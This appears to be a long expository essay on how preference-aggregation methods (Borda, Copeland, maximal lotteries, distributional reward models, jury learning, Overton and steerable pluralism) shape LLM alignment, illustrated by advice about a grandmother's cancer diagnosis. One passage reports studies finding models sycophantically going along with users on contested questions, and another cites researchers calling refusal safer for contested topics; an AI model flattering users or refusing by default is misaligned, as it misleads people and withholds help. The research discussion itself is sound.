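Suppose everyone's first choice is worth 1 to them, their last choice 0, and their middle choice *m*. From the table of rankings, the total satisfaction is 37 + 12*m* for A, 34 + 34*m* for B and 29 + 54*m* for C. A has the highest total if *m* is below about 0.14, B if *m* is between about 0.14 and 0.25, and C if *m* is above 0.25. So even a developer who has decided to maximise average satisfaction cannot tell from these rankings which reply to choose.

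People who care more may answer more consistently. In the Bradley–Terry model, the more strongly someone prefers A to B, the more often they choose A. A developer could therefore estimate how much a person cares by asking them the same question many times. But in practice, developers collect a few comparisons from each of many people and pool them, which hides how much each person cares.

For example, suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and a person's chance of choosing A over B is 1 / (1 + e^(−5d)), where *d* is how much more satisfaction A gives them. In one population everyone is indifferent, so A wins half the comparisons. In another, 40% of people prefer A by 1 point and choose it more than 99% of the time, while 60% prefer B by 0.32 points and choose A about 17% of the time. A again wins about half the comparisons, but it provides 0.21 points more satisfaction on average. Swapping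 A and B shows that the same data are also compatible with an equally large advantage for B.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much this ignorance can lower average satisfaction. They divide the highest average satisfaction any policy could achieve by the average the method achieves. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio across all possible populations. A distortion of 1 would be perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that some population gets only half the average satisfaction it could have had.

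The results depend on how consistently people choose, which is the number 5 in the formula above. If we call it η and each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

When η is 5, the minimum distortion is about 2.5, so even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible satisfaction for some populations. For large η, the Borda rule's distortion is at least about twice the minimum. If training also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with η, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no upper limit.

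These are worst cases constructed for proofs, and they don't show how much satisfaction RLHF loses with typical raters. A high average can also hide a minority's losses, as it may have with PRISM's all-white groups.

Developers could collect more information from each person. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three responses, can reveal much more under certain assumptions about people's preferences. The time a person takes to choose may also show how strongly they feel. PRISM's numerical ratings give some information about this too, but one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

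### When majorities go round in a circle

Majority votes on each pair produced a winner in the 100-rater example because B beat both its rivals. Suppose two of the 17 people in the last row of the table come to prefer telling the grandmother over saying nothing, though asking her is still their first choice. Now A beats B by 51 to 49, B beats C by 51 to 49, and C beats A by 63 to 37. Every reply loses to another, which is called a Condorcet cycle. This can happen even when every rater's ranking is consistent.

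The Copeland rule gives a three-way tie, since each reply wins one contest. *A Minimaximalist Approach* notes that Copeland ties are common, and proposes choosing a reply at random using what social choice theorists call a maximal lottery. The majority margin between two replies is the share of people who prefer the first minus the share who prefer the second. In a maximal lottery, the probabilities are chosen so that the average margin against every alternative is zero or better.

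In this cycle, the maximal lottery picks B with probability 13/15 (about 87%) and A and C with probability 1/15 each. Compared with always answering A, the lottery loses by 2 points when it draws B and wins by 26 points when it draws C. It draws B thirteen times as often as C, so the losses and wins cancel out and the lottery ties with A on average. It also ties with always answering B and with always answering C.

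Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to training. It trains a model to produce responses that people prefer to those of a competing model, rather than fitting a single score to each response. With a fixed set of responses and no penalty for drift, the ideal result is a maximal lottery. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method achieves the lowest possible distortion as η grows, and that this guarantee also holds with the penalty.

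The method protects minorities less than the word "lottery" might suggest. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving aside ties and the drift penalty, Nash learning mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. With the original 100 raters, it would always advise saying nothing, even though 49 of them would rather tell the grandmother. When it does mix, two grandchildren in the same position can get opposite advice by chance. The lottery gives neither of them a reason to follow the advice, though it may be a fair way to divide a prize.

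Liu and colleagues also argue that cycles should be very common. If raters' rankings are drawn at random and every ranking has some chance of being drawn, then as the number of responses increases, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one and the probability of a Condorcet winner approaches zero. This matters because language models can produce any number of responses to a prompt. But among a thousand responses, most cycles could involve paraphrases that nobody much cares about. Real raters' rankings are also more alike than random ones, since almost all raters would put poisoning the grandmother last.

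### What Arrow's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem as proof that no fair way of combining preferences exists. The theorem is more specific. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies it to RLHF. It says that when a group of two or more people ranks three or more options, no rule can satisfy all of these conditions:

- The rule accepts every possible combination of individual rankings and turns it into a consistent ranking for the group.
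- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's preferences always become the group's.

The rules in the 100-rater example violate different conditions. The Borda rule violates independence. If every rater moved A to last place without changing how they ranked B and C against each other, B would overtake C. The same weakness makes the winner depend on which candidates are included. Majority votes on pairs satisfy independence, but they can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. The Copeland rule always produces a ranking, sometimes with ties, but it violates independence. Maximal lotteries produce probabilities, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

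It also has less force when people's opinions follow a pattern. Suppose the replies lie on a line from telling to saying nothing, with asking (C) in the middle, and everyone prefers replies closer to their favourite. Nobody would then rank asking last. If the 17 people who rank it last in the example moved it up to second place, C would beat B by 66 to 34 and A by 63 to 37. The majority and Borda rules would then both choose C, but plurality would still choose A.

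The theorem does not make all rules equally good, either. Plurality chose a reply that loses to each of its rivals. The Borda rule can never do this when raters compare all pairs equally often. *Split Cycle* (2020) presents a rule that is unaffected by clones and always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (2025) compares rules for electing several winners, using real preferences over five options. A rule that counts only first choices violated a condition about Condorcet winners 34% of the time, compared with 5% for the Borda rule. Averaged over all the conditions tested, the rates were 5.5% and 1.5%. A designer still has to decide which conditions matter most.

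### How often do the rules disagree?

I made the 100-rater example so that the rules would disagree. A developer could reply that the rules usually agree on real data, in which case the choice between them would matter little.

There is a good deal of evidence that different voting rules often agree. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, assembled 7,582 sets of rankings and sampled from them to create elections with 15 candidates and 30 voters. Of these elections, 86% had a Condorcet winner. The rate at which two rules chose the same winner ranged from 74% for Borda and plurality to 96% for two rules that eliminate candidates in rounds. Earlier studies found even more agreement, often with fewer candidates and many more voters. In PRISM, the different rules that Kirk and colleagues used also ranked the language models in much the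 same order.

Theory gives similar figures for elections with three options. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) assumes a very large number of voters and treats every possible division of them among the six possible rankings as equally likely. Plurality and Borda then produce the same winner 82% of the time, but all the rules that award points by position, including these two, produce the same winner only 52% of the time.

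Boehmer and Schaar's average includes elections with and without a Condorcet winner. In those without one, agreement fell by 27 to 48 percentage points for every pair of rules except the two that eliminate candidates in rounds. They concluded that rules mostly agree because they tend to choose a Condorcet winner when one exists. Most of their "voters" were also not people with opinions. In one dataset, each voter was a week's ranking of tennis players, and rankings from neighbouring weeks are naturally similar. In another, each voter was a measure of the quality of life in different cities, and only 37% of those elections had a Condorcet winner. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) similarly treated measures of language models' performance, such as accuracy and speed, as voters, and found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects. However, it counted a subject if a search through many combinations found even one cycle.

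Disagreement about the grandmother may be more like the city rankings than the tennis, because people judge by different standards, such as honesty, family loyalty and peace of mind. This is a guess, since none of these studies asked people to rank answers to moral questions. Developers who have kept the individual comparisons could test it by applying several rules to each prompt and seeing where the winner changes. Those who have kept only the majority's choice for each pair can calculate the Copeland winner but not the Borda winner.

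## Can a reward model keep disagreement instead of voting it away?

The plurality, Borda and Copeland rules each turned 100 people's rankings into a single winner, without recording how many people objected. A developer could put off choosing a rule by using a distributional reward model, which predicts the spread of raters' scores. These models keep information that ordinary training discards, although they predict disagreement only roughly. But the chatbot still has to send a reply, so the developer eventually needs a rule for choosing one based on the predicted spread.

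### Two replies with the same average

Suppose raters score two replies to the grandchild on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone gives 6 to a mild reply, which suggests talking to the family again. The other reply says to tell the grandmother tonight. Half the raters give it 10 and half give it 2, so both replies average 6.

A single-score reward model trained on these ratings gives both replies a 6. One trained only on comparisons between the two also scores them equally, because half the raters prefer each. A distributional model can predict a standard deviation of 0 for ratings of the mild reply and 4 for ratings of the divisive one. Unlike the equal scores, the standard deviation of 4 gives a developer a reason to collect more ratings or ask people why they disagree.

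Keeping every rating in the training data, as Ali and colleagues did, does not by itself make a model predict disagreement.

### Learning a spread from comparisons

If raters give numerical scores, a model can learn to predict what share of them will give each score. But most preference data record only which of two responses a rater preferred. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), which also proved the Borda connection for raters with different preferences, showed how to estimate a spread of scores from comparisons alone.

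Their mean-and-variance model gives each response a bell curve of scores, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To predict a comparison, it imagines drawing one score from each response's curve and seeing which is higher:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

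We can learn the spread of the mild and divisive replies only by comparing them with other replies, because any two curves with equal means predict an even split. Suppose everyone rates a third reply 4. The mild reply always beats it, but the divisive one beats it only half the time. A Bradley–Terry model that scores the mild and divisive replies equally must give them the same chance against the third, whereas a mean-and-variance model can explain the difference by giving the divisive reply a wider curve.

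A bell curve can't fit the divisive reply's ratings perfectly. With a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, it predicts that the divisive reply beats the third reply 69% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. The curve puts most raters near 6, but nobody gave the divisive reply a 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a categorical model, which predicts the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can put half the raters at 2 and half at 10.

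Both versions draw the two scores independently, as if different people had rated each response. Suppose half the raters give two wordings of the divisive reply 10 and 9, and the other half give them 2 and 1. Every rater prefers the first wording, but with independent draws it wins only three times in four.

The spread also measures more than differences in values. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, including who the rater is, careless mistakes and differences in instructions. When they trained models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, the models attributed more of the variation to hidden context than models trained on either set of ratings alone. A developer can therefore infer from a wide spread that something is dividing the raters, but not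 that they disagree about morality.

They also prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which responses give more satisfaction on average. Since the average can be calculated from the full spread, comparisons can't always reveal the full spread either.

### How well do these models find disagreement?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models could distinguish pairs of responses that divided raters from pairs on which raters agreed. It used two datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each). Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting cases where no rater had more than a slight preference.

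The researchers measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen divisive pair of responses as more divisive than a randomly chosen non-divisive pair. For models that give each response a single score, they treated a small gap between the two scores as a sign of disagreement. These models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority's. A small gap is a poor sign of disagreement because it can also mean that everyone finds the two responses about equally good.

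Distributional models scored between 0.55 and 0.65. The mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues scored lowest. A modified version, which accounted for the same person rating both responses and distinguished slight preferences from strong ones, did better. The best model predicted how many raters would give a response each of HelpSteer2's five scores. On MultiPref, the modified mean-and-variance model matched the best single-score model at identifying the response raters preferred (both were 66% accurate), so predicting disagreement did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

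Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe the distributional models as effective at finding disagreement. This seems generous, because a score of 0.65 means the models get the order wrong about a third of the time. Most of the disagreement was also not about morality. In a sample of divisive pairs, length played a part in about 40% of cases, including one where raters disagreed over whether a question about gold and silver necklaces deserved 356 words or 53. The choice between complying with a request and refusing it played a part in only about 5%.

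The researchers then used their best model to search another collection for the prompts most likely to divide people. Twenty-one of the top 50 produced a disagreement between complying and refusing. So even an inaccurate model may help find prompts that a person should look at.

More recent work finds similar limits. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), the models predict more disagreement where people actually disagree more, but they understate the difference between slightly and highly divisive items. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings often form clusters or opposing camps, like the 10s and 2s in the example, and that a model able to predict several peaks does so more often when people disagree more.

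### Predicting each rater

A predicted spread shows how many people will object to a reply but not who they are. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a comment's toxicity. The user of the system then specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching people from the dataset, averages their predicted ratings each time, and reports the median of those averages.

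On a five-point scale, the model's predictions of the combined rating were off by an average of 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for a standard model trained on combined ratings. For individual jurors' ratings, the errors were 0.62 and 1.05, respectively. These figures are from 2022, and part of the advantage probably came from data on which people had rated each comment. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein made this point about their own similar model in *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023).

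*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of jury learning on five datasets. It was often among the second-best methods but did much worse on the toxicity dataset. Only 40% of the raters in that dataset appeared in both the training and test data, compared with at least 85% in the others, so the method may have predicted poorly for raters it had not seen in training. Orlikowski and colleagues had the same difficulty with new raters.

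Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose the makeup of juries. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people found in the original dataset, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. The results therefore depended partly on the moderators' choices, and other moderators might have chosen differently.

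Fleisig and colleagues object that a moderator choosing a jury may not recognise which group a comment targets, and may pick jurors who confirm the moderator's own views. Their system predicts which group is targeted and how its members would rate the comment. They argue that members of the targeted group are the most affected and usually know most about the harm. This removes the moderator's choice, but only because the researchers had already decided whose opinion should count. The method would also be hard to apply to the grandmother's case, because the advice affects both her and her family.

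Their model predicted individual ratings best when it had both demographic information and answers to a survey about people's experiences online. The average error fell from 0.88 to 0.69. But fewer than 9% of the combinations of answers belonged to more than one person, so the model may partly have learned to recognise individuals.

### An ensemble without rater labels

Developers often don't know who gave each rating, or don't want to collect personal information. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, represent disagreement without that information. They train several reward models and weight them so that the total weight of the models that score one response above another matches the share of raters who prefer that response. If 60% of raters prefer telling the grandmother, models with 60% of the weight should score that response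 higher.

They build this ensemble one model at a time. The first model learns from the proportion of raters who preferred each response, not just the majority's choice. Each later model focuses on the comparisons where the existing ensemble is furthest from the raters' actual proportions, and the researchers then recalculate all the weights.

On four datasets, ensembles of two to four models often matched the share of raters preferring each response better than any single model could if it had to pick one response in every comparison. If 60% of raters prefer a response, a single model that picks it is off by 40 percentage points, while two models weighted 0.6 and 0.4 can match the 60% exactly. This baseline is fairly easy to beat, because a single Bradley–Terry model can also predict 60% for one pair. The ensemble's more distinctive advantage is that each of its models ranks responses consistently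 in its own way, so a developer can train a separate chatbot on each.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues point out that many different populations could produce the same proportions, so the ensemble's models need not correspond to real groups of people. For example, suppose half a population ranks telling the grandmother first, asking how much she wants to know second, and saying nothing third, while the other half ranks them in reverse. In another population, half rank asking first, telling second, and saying nothing third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Both populations split 50–50 on every comparison, but nobody in the first ranks asking last, and nobody in the second ranks telling last. A developer who wanted to avoid anyone's least favourite reply would have to know which population they had, and couldn't learn that from the comparisons.

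The researchers also say their method may be unsuitable for highly contested or sensitive questions. This is a serious limitation, since the contingency worry is mostly about contested questions. They say a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer in these cases, though a neutral answer can have a hidden bias.

### More than one acceptable reply

The way developers ask for judgments can also exaggerate disagreement. Someone who has to choose the better of two responses may be happy with either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, instead asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable. One of the paper's examples is the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A method that rewards only the most popular answer would discard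 the other, even if most people accept both.

Three people judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts, and for 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support, meaning that at least two of the three people accepted them. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgment were an independent draw with a 65% chance of acceptance, about 80% of prompts would have at least two majority-supported responses. The 79% therefore mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses, rather than hidden points of agreement on particular prompts. When the researchers required all three people to accept a response, only 21.5% of prompts had at least two accepted responses, compared with about 18% expected by chance.

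Chua and colleagues say that their sample was too small to represent Malaysia. They also argue that a larger or more representative sample would not solve the problem if training still kept a single winner. They are right that ordinary training discards disagreement. A developer can also avoid imposing an unpopular reply by asking people which replies are acceptable, but if most people accept both telling the grandmother and staying silent, the developer still has to pick one.

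### Choosing a reply from a spread

Even a perfect prediction of the raters' scores would describe only a particular population. If 80% of another population loved the divisive reply and 20% hated it, its average would be 8.4 instead of 6. A distributional model trained on the first population couldn't predict this from its training data. Jury learning can change the proportions if the dataset records the relevant characteristics, but it can't add people whom the sampling frame missed. An ensemble trained without rater labels can't be reweighted by group.

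The developer must also choose a rule. The table shows the results of several rules for the opening pair and for a variant in which 90% of raters give the divisive reply 10 and 10% give it 2. In the variant, the divisive reply averages 9.2, with a standard deviation of 2.4.

| Rule | Half love it, half hate it | 90% love it, 10% hate it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | Tie | Divisive |
| Best score from the least satisfied rater | Mild | Mild |
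| Lowest standard deviation | Mild | Mild |
| Average minus one standard deviation | Mild | Divisive |
| Average minus two standard deviations | Mild | Mild |
| Favourite of a randomly drawn rater | Either, 50% each | Divisive, 90% of the time |

Under the highest-average rule, the opening pair is so closely balanced that a small change in the mix of raters can change the winner. The divisive reply wins if 51% of raters love it and loses if 49% do. The cautious rules are less sensitive to the exact proportions, but they can let a small minority block a reply that nearly everyone loves. In the variant, this happens when the rule subtracts two standard deviations but not when it subtracts one. A developer can't work out from the predicted spread how many to subtract.

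Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest another cautious rule, comparing replies by a low percentile of their predicted scores. They used the 1st percentile to steer away from helpful but harmful replies. In the variant, the mild reply wins at the 1st percentile, where the divisive reply scores 2, but the divisive reply wins at the 20th, where it scores 10.

Protecting the worst-off group instead of the worst-off individual requires the developer to define the groups. Suppose religious people hate the divisive reply and everyone else loves it. If the developer groups people by religion, the religious group gives that reply an average of 2 and the mild reply wins. If the developer groups the same people by age, and half of each age group hates the divisive reply and half loves it, both replies average 6 in every group.

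Cautious rules can also conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot, most of whose users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income American students pay for college. Suppose the 80% who are well off rate a reply about the grants 5 and a reply without them 6, while the other 20% rate the replies 10 and 2. The reply about grants has the higher average (6 to 5.2) and is better for the worst-off rater (5 to 2). But its ratings have a higher standard deviation (2 to 1.6), so a rule that chooses the least divisive reply would leave out information that poorer students need.

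Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, tested several cautious rules for choosing among a model's candidate responses. One of their rules replaces the average with

V = −(1/β) × ln(average of e^(−βR))

where R is a rating and a larger β gives low ratings more influence. In the variant, the divisive reply has a V of about 8.8 if β is 0.1 and 4.3 if β is 1. The mild reply always has a V of 6, so it wins only with the larger β. Another rule finds the responses whose V is within a set margin of the best and picks the one that is least controversial.

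When people rated the chosen responses to a set of general-purpose questions, this last, cautious rule scored 8.08 on average, compared with 7.56 for choosing the highest estimated average. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, the scores were 8.34 and 7.62. If the estimated averages were exactly right, no rule could do better on average than choosing the highest one, so the gain must come from errors in the estimates, which the cautious rule handled better. That is a good practical reason to use it, but it doesn't settle how much weight a minority should have when the estimates are accurate.

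Ratings from several people are usually unavailable when a chatbot is in use, so Zou and colleagues also estimated disagreement by rewording a response and measuring how much a reward model's score changed. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, where 1 would be a perfect match, and 0.41 after they adjusted for the response's length and average score. A large change may be a useful warning sign, but people could still disagree about a response that a reward model scores consistently.

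Picking a rater at random and using their favourite answer gives each answer a chance proportional to its support. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest a version of this for their ensembles, where the system picks one model at random each time, and they recommend it especially for creative work. Like a maximal lottery, it could give two families opposite advice by chance. The researchers also suggest presenting several views or matching the model to the user's stated preferences, but matching would let the grandchild's preferences decide a question about the grandmother.

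### Changing the rule without new ratings

The developer still has to make choices, but distributional models make them easier to see and revise. A developer that has kept only majority labels can't find out what a more cautious rule would have chosen. If it can predict the spread of ratings, it can apply every rule in the table to the same prompt, and with jury learning it can change the jury without recruiting anyone. The methods of Zou and colleagues don't require retraining the chatbot. But if the developer has already used a rule to train the chatbot, changing the rule would require more training, though no new ratings.

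This is a substantial advantage, because a developer can now estimate which verdicts other raters would have changed. Gordon and colleagues' system can find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. Suppose a jury of ten chooses between the mild and divisive replies by their average scores. If nine jurors love the divisive reply, five of them might have to be replaced with jurors who dislike it before the mild reply wins. If only five love it, replacing one could be enough. The first verdict depends less on who happened to be on the jury.

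These results are only as accurate as the predictions of how people would vote, and they cover only the kinds of people in the dataset. The developer also has to choose which alternative juries and rules to test. But if it publishes the results, outsiders can see that a verdict depends on, say, subtracting two standard deviations instead of one, and can argue that the developer should have subtracted one.

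## Can a model avoid choosing by presenting several views?

A chatbot can answer a disputed question without taking one side. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) described three alternatives. A model could present every reasonable view, answer from a perspective that someone selects, or vary its answers in proportion to a population's opinions. Each leaves the developer with something to decide, and none works well when a system has to act.

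### Three replies to the grandchild

Suppose 50% of a population would tell the grandmother about her cancer, 30% would ask how much she wants to know, and 20% would say nothing.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. The Overton window for a question is the set of all reasonable answers to it, and an Overton-pluralistic model gives all of them.

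A steerably pluralistic model takes a question and an attribute, such as a value, a culture or a school of thought, and gives a reply that faithfully reflects the attribute. A distributionally pluralistic model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. (This is different from a distributional reward model, which doesn't itself answer users.)

| Kind | Reply about the grandmother | What the developer still decides |
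|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the case for telling her, for asking her and for saying nothing | Which views are reasonable |
| Steerable | Argues for silence if the grandchild asks for a view that puts family harmony first | Which perspectives are available, and which is the default |
| Distributional | Advises telling her in 50% of conversations, asking in 30% and silence in 20% | Whose opinions set the proportions |

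One model may be unable to satisfy all three kinds of pluralism at once. A model that always lists three views never gives just one, as most people in the population would. Sorensen and colleagues suggest different kinds for different purposes, mainly distributional pluralism for simulating populations, for example to try out a survey, and Overton pluralism for giving advice.

### Who decides what is reasonable?

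Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying a population, grouping similar answers, and keeping those that enough people find reasonable. The reply to the grandchild would include silence as an option if the developer required 10% support, but not if it required 25%. Silence could also reach 25% in a population where more families follow the custom of hiding a diagnosis.

Popular support can also make a claim count as reasonable when the evidence is against it. If many people believe that bad news makes tumours grow faster, the definition might admit that belief. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger of false balance and suggest that a model could state how much support or certainty each answer has. The grandchild would then learn that half the population would tell her, so the reply would still depend on which population was chosen.

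Even when the views to present are settled, a model can spend four sentences on the case for telling her and half a sentence on the case for silence. For clinical decisions, *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) measured whether a model mentioned the relevant values (coverage) separately from how much it emphasised them. When it weighted the values by physicians' own choices, coverage averaged 0.85, which is high, though patients might have weighted them differently.

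### How much of the window do models cover?

In the most direct test, people judged whether replies represented their own views. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person wrote down their view on three of 60 questions about politics, religion, family and other contested subjects, rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' replies represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted similarly and treated each group as a viewpoint. A reply counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating was at least 4.

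On average, the eight models covered 39% of the viewpoints on a question. Taking the best reply for each viewpoint from any of the models would have covered 69%. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by how many people held them, the average was 48%. By that measure, a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 52%, higher than seven of the eight models.

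These figures probably exaggerate how many views the models left out. Someone who thinks the family is lying to the grandmother might give a balanced reply a 3 because it states their view fairly but also defends the family. Most of the groups were also small. About 60 people answered each question, and the voting split them into seven to ten groups. The largest group held about half of the people on average, so the others typically had three to five members, and one person's rating could decide whether a viewpoint counted as covered. The averages over 60 questions are steadier, but the models' ranking depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on 15 political questions and worst on the other 45 by the weighted measure.

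Among the seven models that also appeared in a separate study of political slant, those that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues have a plausible explanation: a bland centrist reply can seem neutral while leaving out minority views.

All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and a new human study for every release would be expensive. The researchers therefore tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict participants' ratings on the political questions, and reported a rank correlation of 0.88 between the human and predicted results. But each comparison replaced only one model's ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight by their predicted scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the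 human ranking, mainly because the predictions put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people put it seventh. A developer who relied on the predictions could easily pick the wrong model.

Training can make a model cover more perspectives. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching more of a reference list of perspectives without repeating themselves. One 3-billion-parameter model had an average coverage score of 27.2 when they simply told it to give several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. But the reference perspectives were machine-written, and people had only reviewed them. The researchers also used a language model to top up any list with fewer than five, so the trained model partly learned to give views another model had generated as reasonable. Topping up the lists this way could add views that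 few people hold, or split one view into several. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that current models tend to overestimate how many distinct viewpoints a discussion contains.

Coverage also depends on what the user has said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) extracted opinions from about 1,200 Reddit threads and measured how many appeared in models' replies. Models covered fewer once the user had revealed a belief. A grandchild who writes "I think my family is wrong" may therefore hear less of the case for silence, which they have probably considered least. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) similarly found, in a small test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, that both models tended to go along with users on contested questions. Both models also scored poorly at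 revising a position for good reasons instead of under pressure.

Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed during peer review to describe their results as specific to the site. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) surveyed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing Overton coverage within a particular country or subgroup.

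### Steering towards a stereotype

Steerable pluralism gives the user more control, but the developer still decides which perspectives the user can choose. A developer might offer Catholic, Confucian and utilitarian perspectives and refuse to offer a racist one. Sorensen and colleagues note that drawing this line is as subjective as deciding which answers are reasonable. Some perspectives may also be unavailable even though no one banned them. *POW* (2025) tested models' political positions indirectly and found that most models seemed unable or unwilling to express authoritarian-left or liberal-right views.

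The default also matters, because steerability has no effect when a grandchild asks what to do without picking a perspective. A developer could have the model guess one from the user's country or religion, but people in the same church disagree about what to do at a deathbed.

A steered model can change its answers a great deal without becoming more accurate. Wu and Bodhwani propose measuring the improvement as

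gain = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers)

Suppose 60% of the members of the family's church favour silence. By default, a model advises silence 20% of the time, which is 40 points too low. When told to answer as a member of the church, it advises silence every time, which is 40 points too high. The instruction has moved its answers by 80 points without bringing them any closer to the members' views. Wu and Bodhwani recommend including questions on which groups hardly differ, since a model that invents differences there is relying on stereotypes.

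A model can also reach the correct answer from the wrong values. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared models with the policies of different organisations. In one area of decision-making, models that differed widely in how well they followed the intended reasoning made about equally accurate final decisions. In the grandmother's case, two models could both advise against telling her, one because elders should decide and the other because bad news is distressing. Their advice would differ if the family's eldest member wanted her told.

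### Matching a population's proportions

Sorensen and colleagues suspected that the training that makes models helpful and safe also makes them worse at matching the range of answers in a population. Training a model only to predict text pushes it to match how often people give each answer. Training it towards high rewards does not preserve those frequencies, because it can exaggerate a small majority.

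To test this, they gave models multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys before and after this further training, which included instruction tuning and, for some models, RLHF. They measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and people's, where 0 is a perfect match. Almost every model matched people less well after the training, and none had matched them well before it. The distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. For comparison, the distance between Americans' and Japanese people's answers was 0.26. The models' answers also became less varied.

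These models are old, and the size of the effect may have changed. More recently, Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all of 21 models gave secular, self-expressive answers. This suggests that the range is still narrow, but not that instruction tuning is the cause.

When a model's answers become more alike, each one may also cover more views. If a model used to advise telling the grandmother half the time and staying silent the other half, and now always explains both options, its answers vary less but each is more informative. A multiple-choice test would miss this change. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) allowed for it by classifying free-text answers to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that real disagreements often have more than two sides.

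A model can also match the whole population while getting every group wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group favour an option. A model that reverses the two figures still gets the overall 50% right. If the groups were religious and secular families, the model would misrepresent both whenever someone asked about either one.

Even a model that perfectly matched the distribution of people's opinions would have the drawback of any lottery over replies, since a fifth of grandchildren would hear only the case for silence. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a distributional model will also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer restricts it to reasonable answers.

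### When the system has to act

Suppose the family uses an AI assistant to manage the grandmother's email, and a hospital letter arrives with her diagnosis. The assistant could explain the case for showing her the letter and the case for holding it back, but it would still have to do one or the other. Waiting for the family to agree would keep the letter from her in the meantime, which is what those who favour silence want. Steering does not help if the grandchild and the grandchild's father give opposite instructions, and acting in proportion to public opinion would mean choosing at random whether to show her the letter.

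*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) notes that AI agents often represent several parties, and cites separate work arguing that no single system can be fairly aligned with all of them. That is a strong claim, but representing several parties makes fair alignment harder for an agent than for a chatbot.

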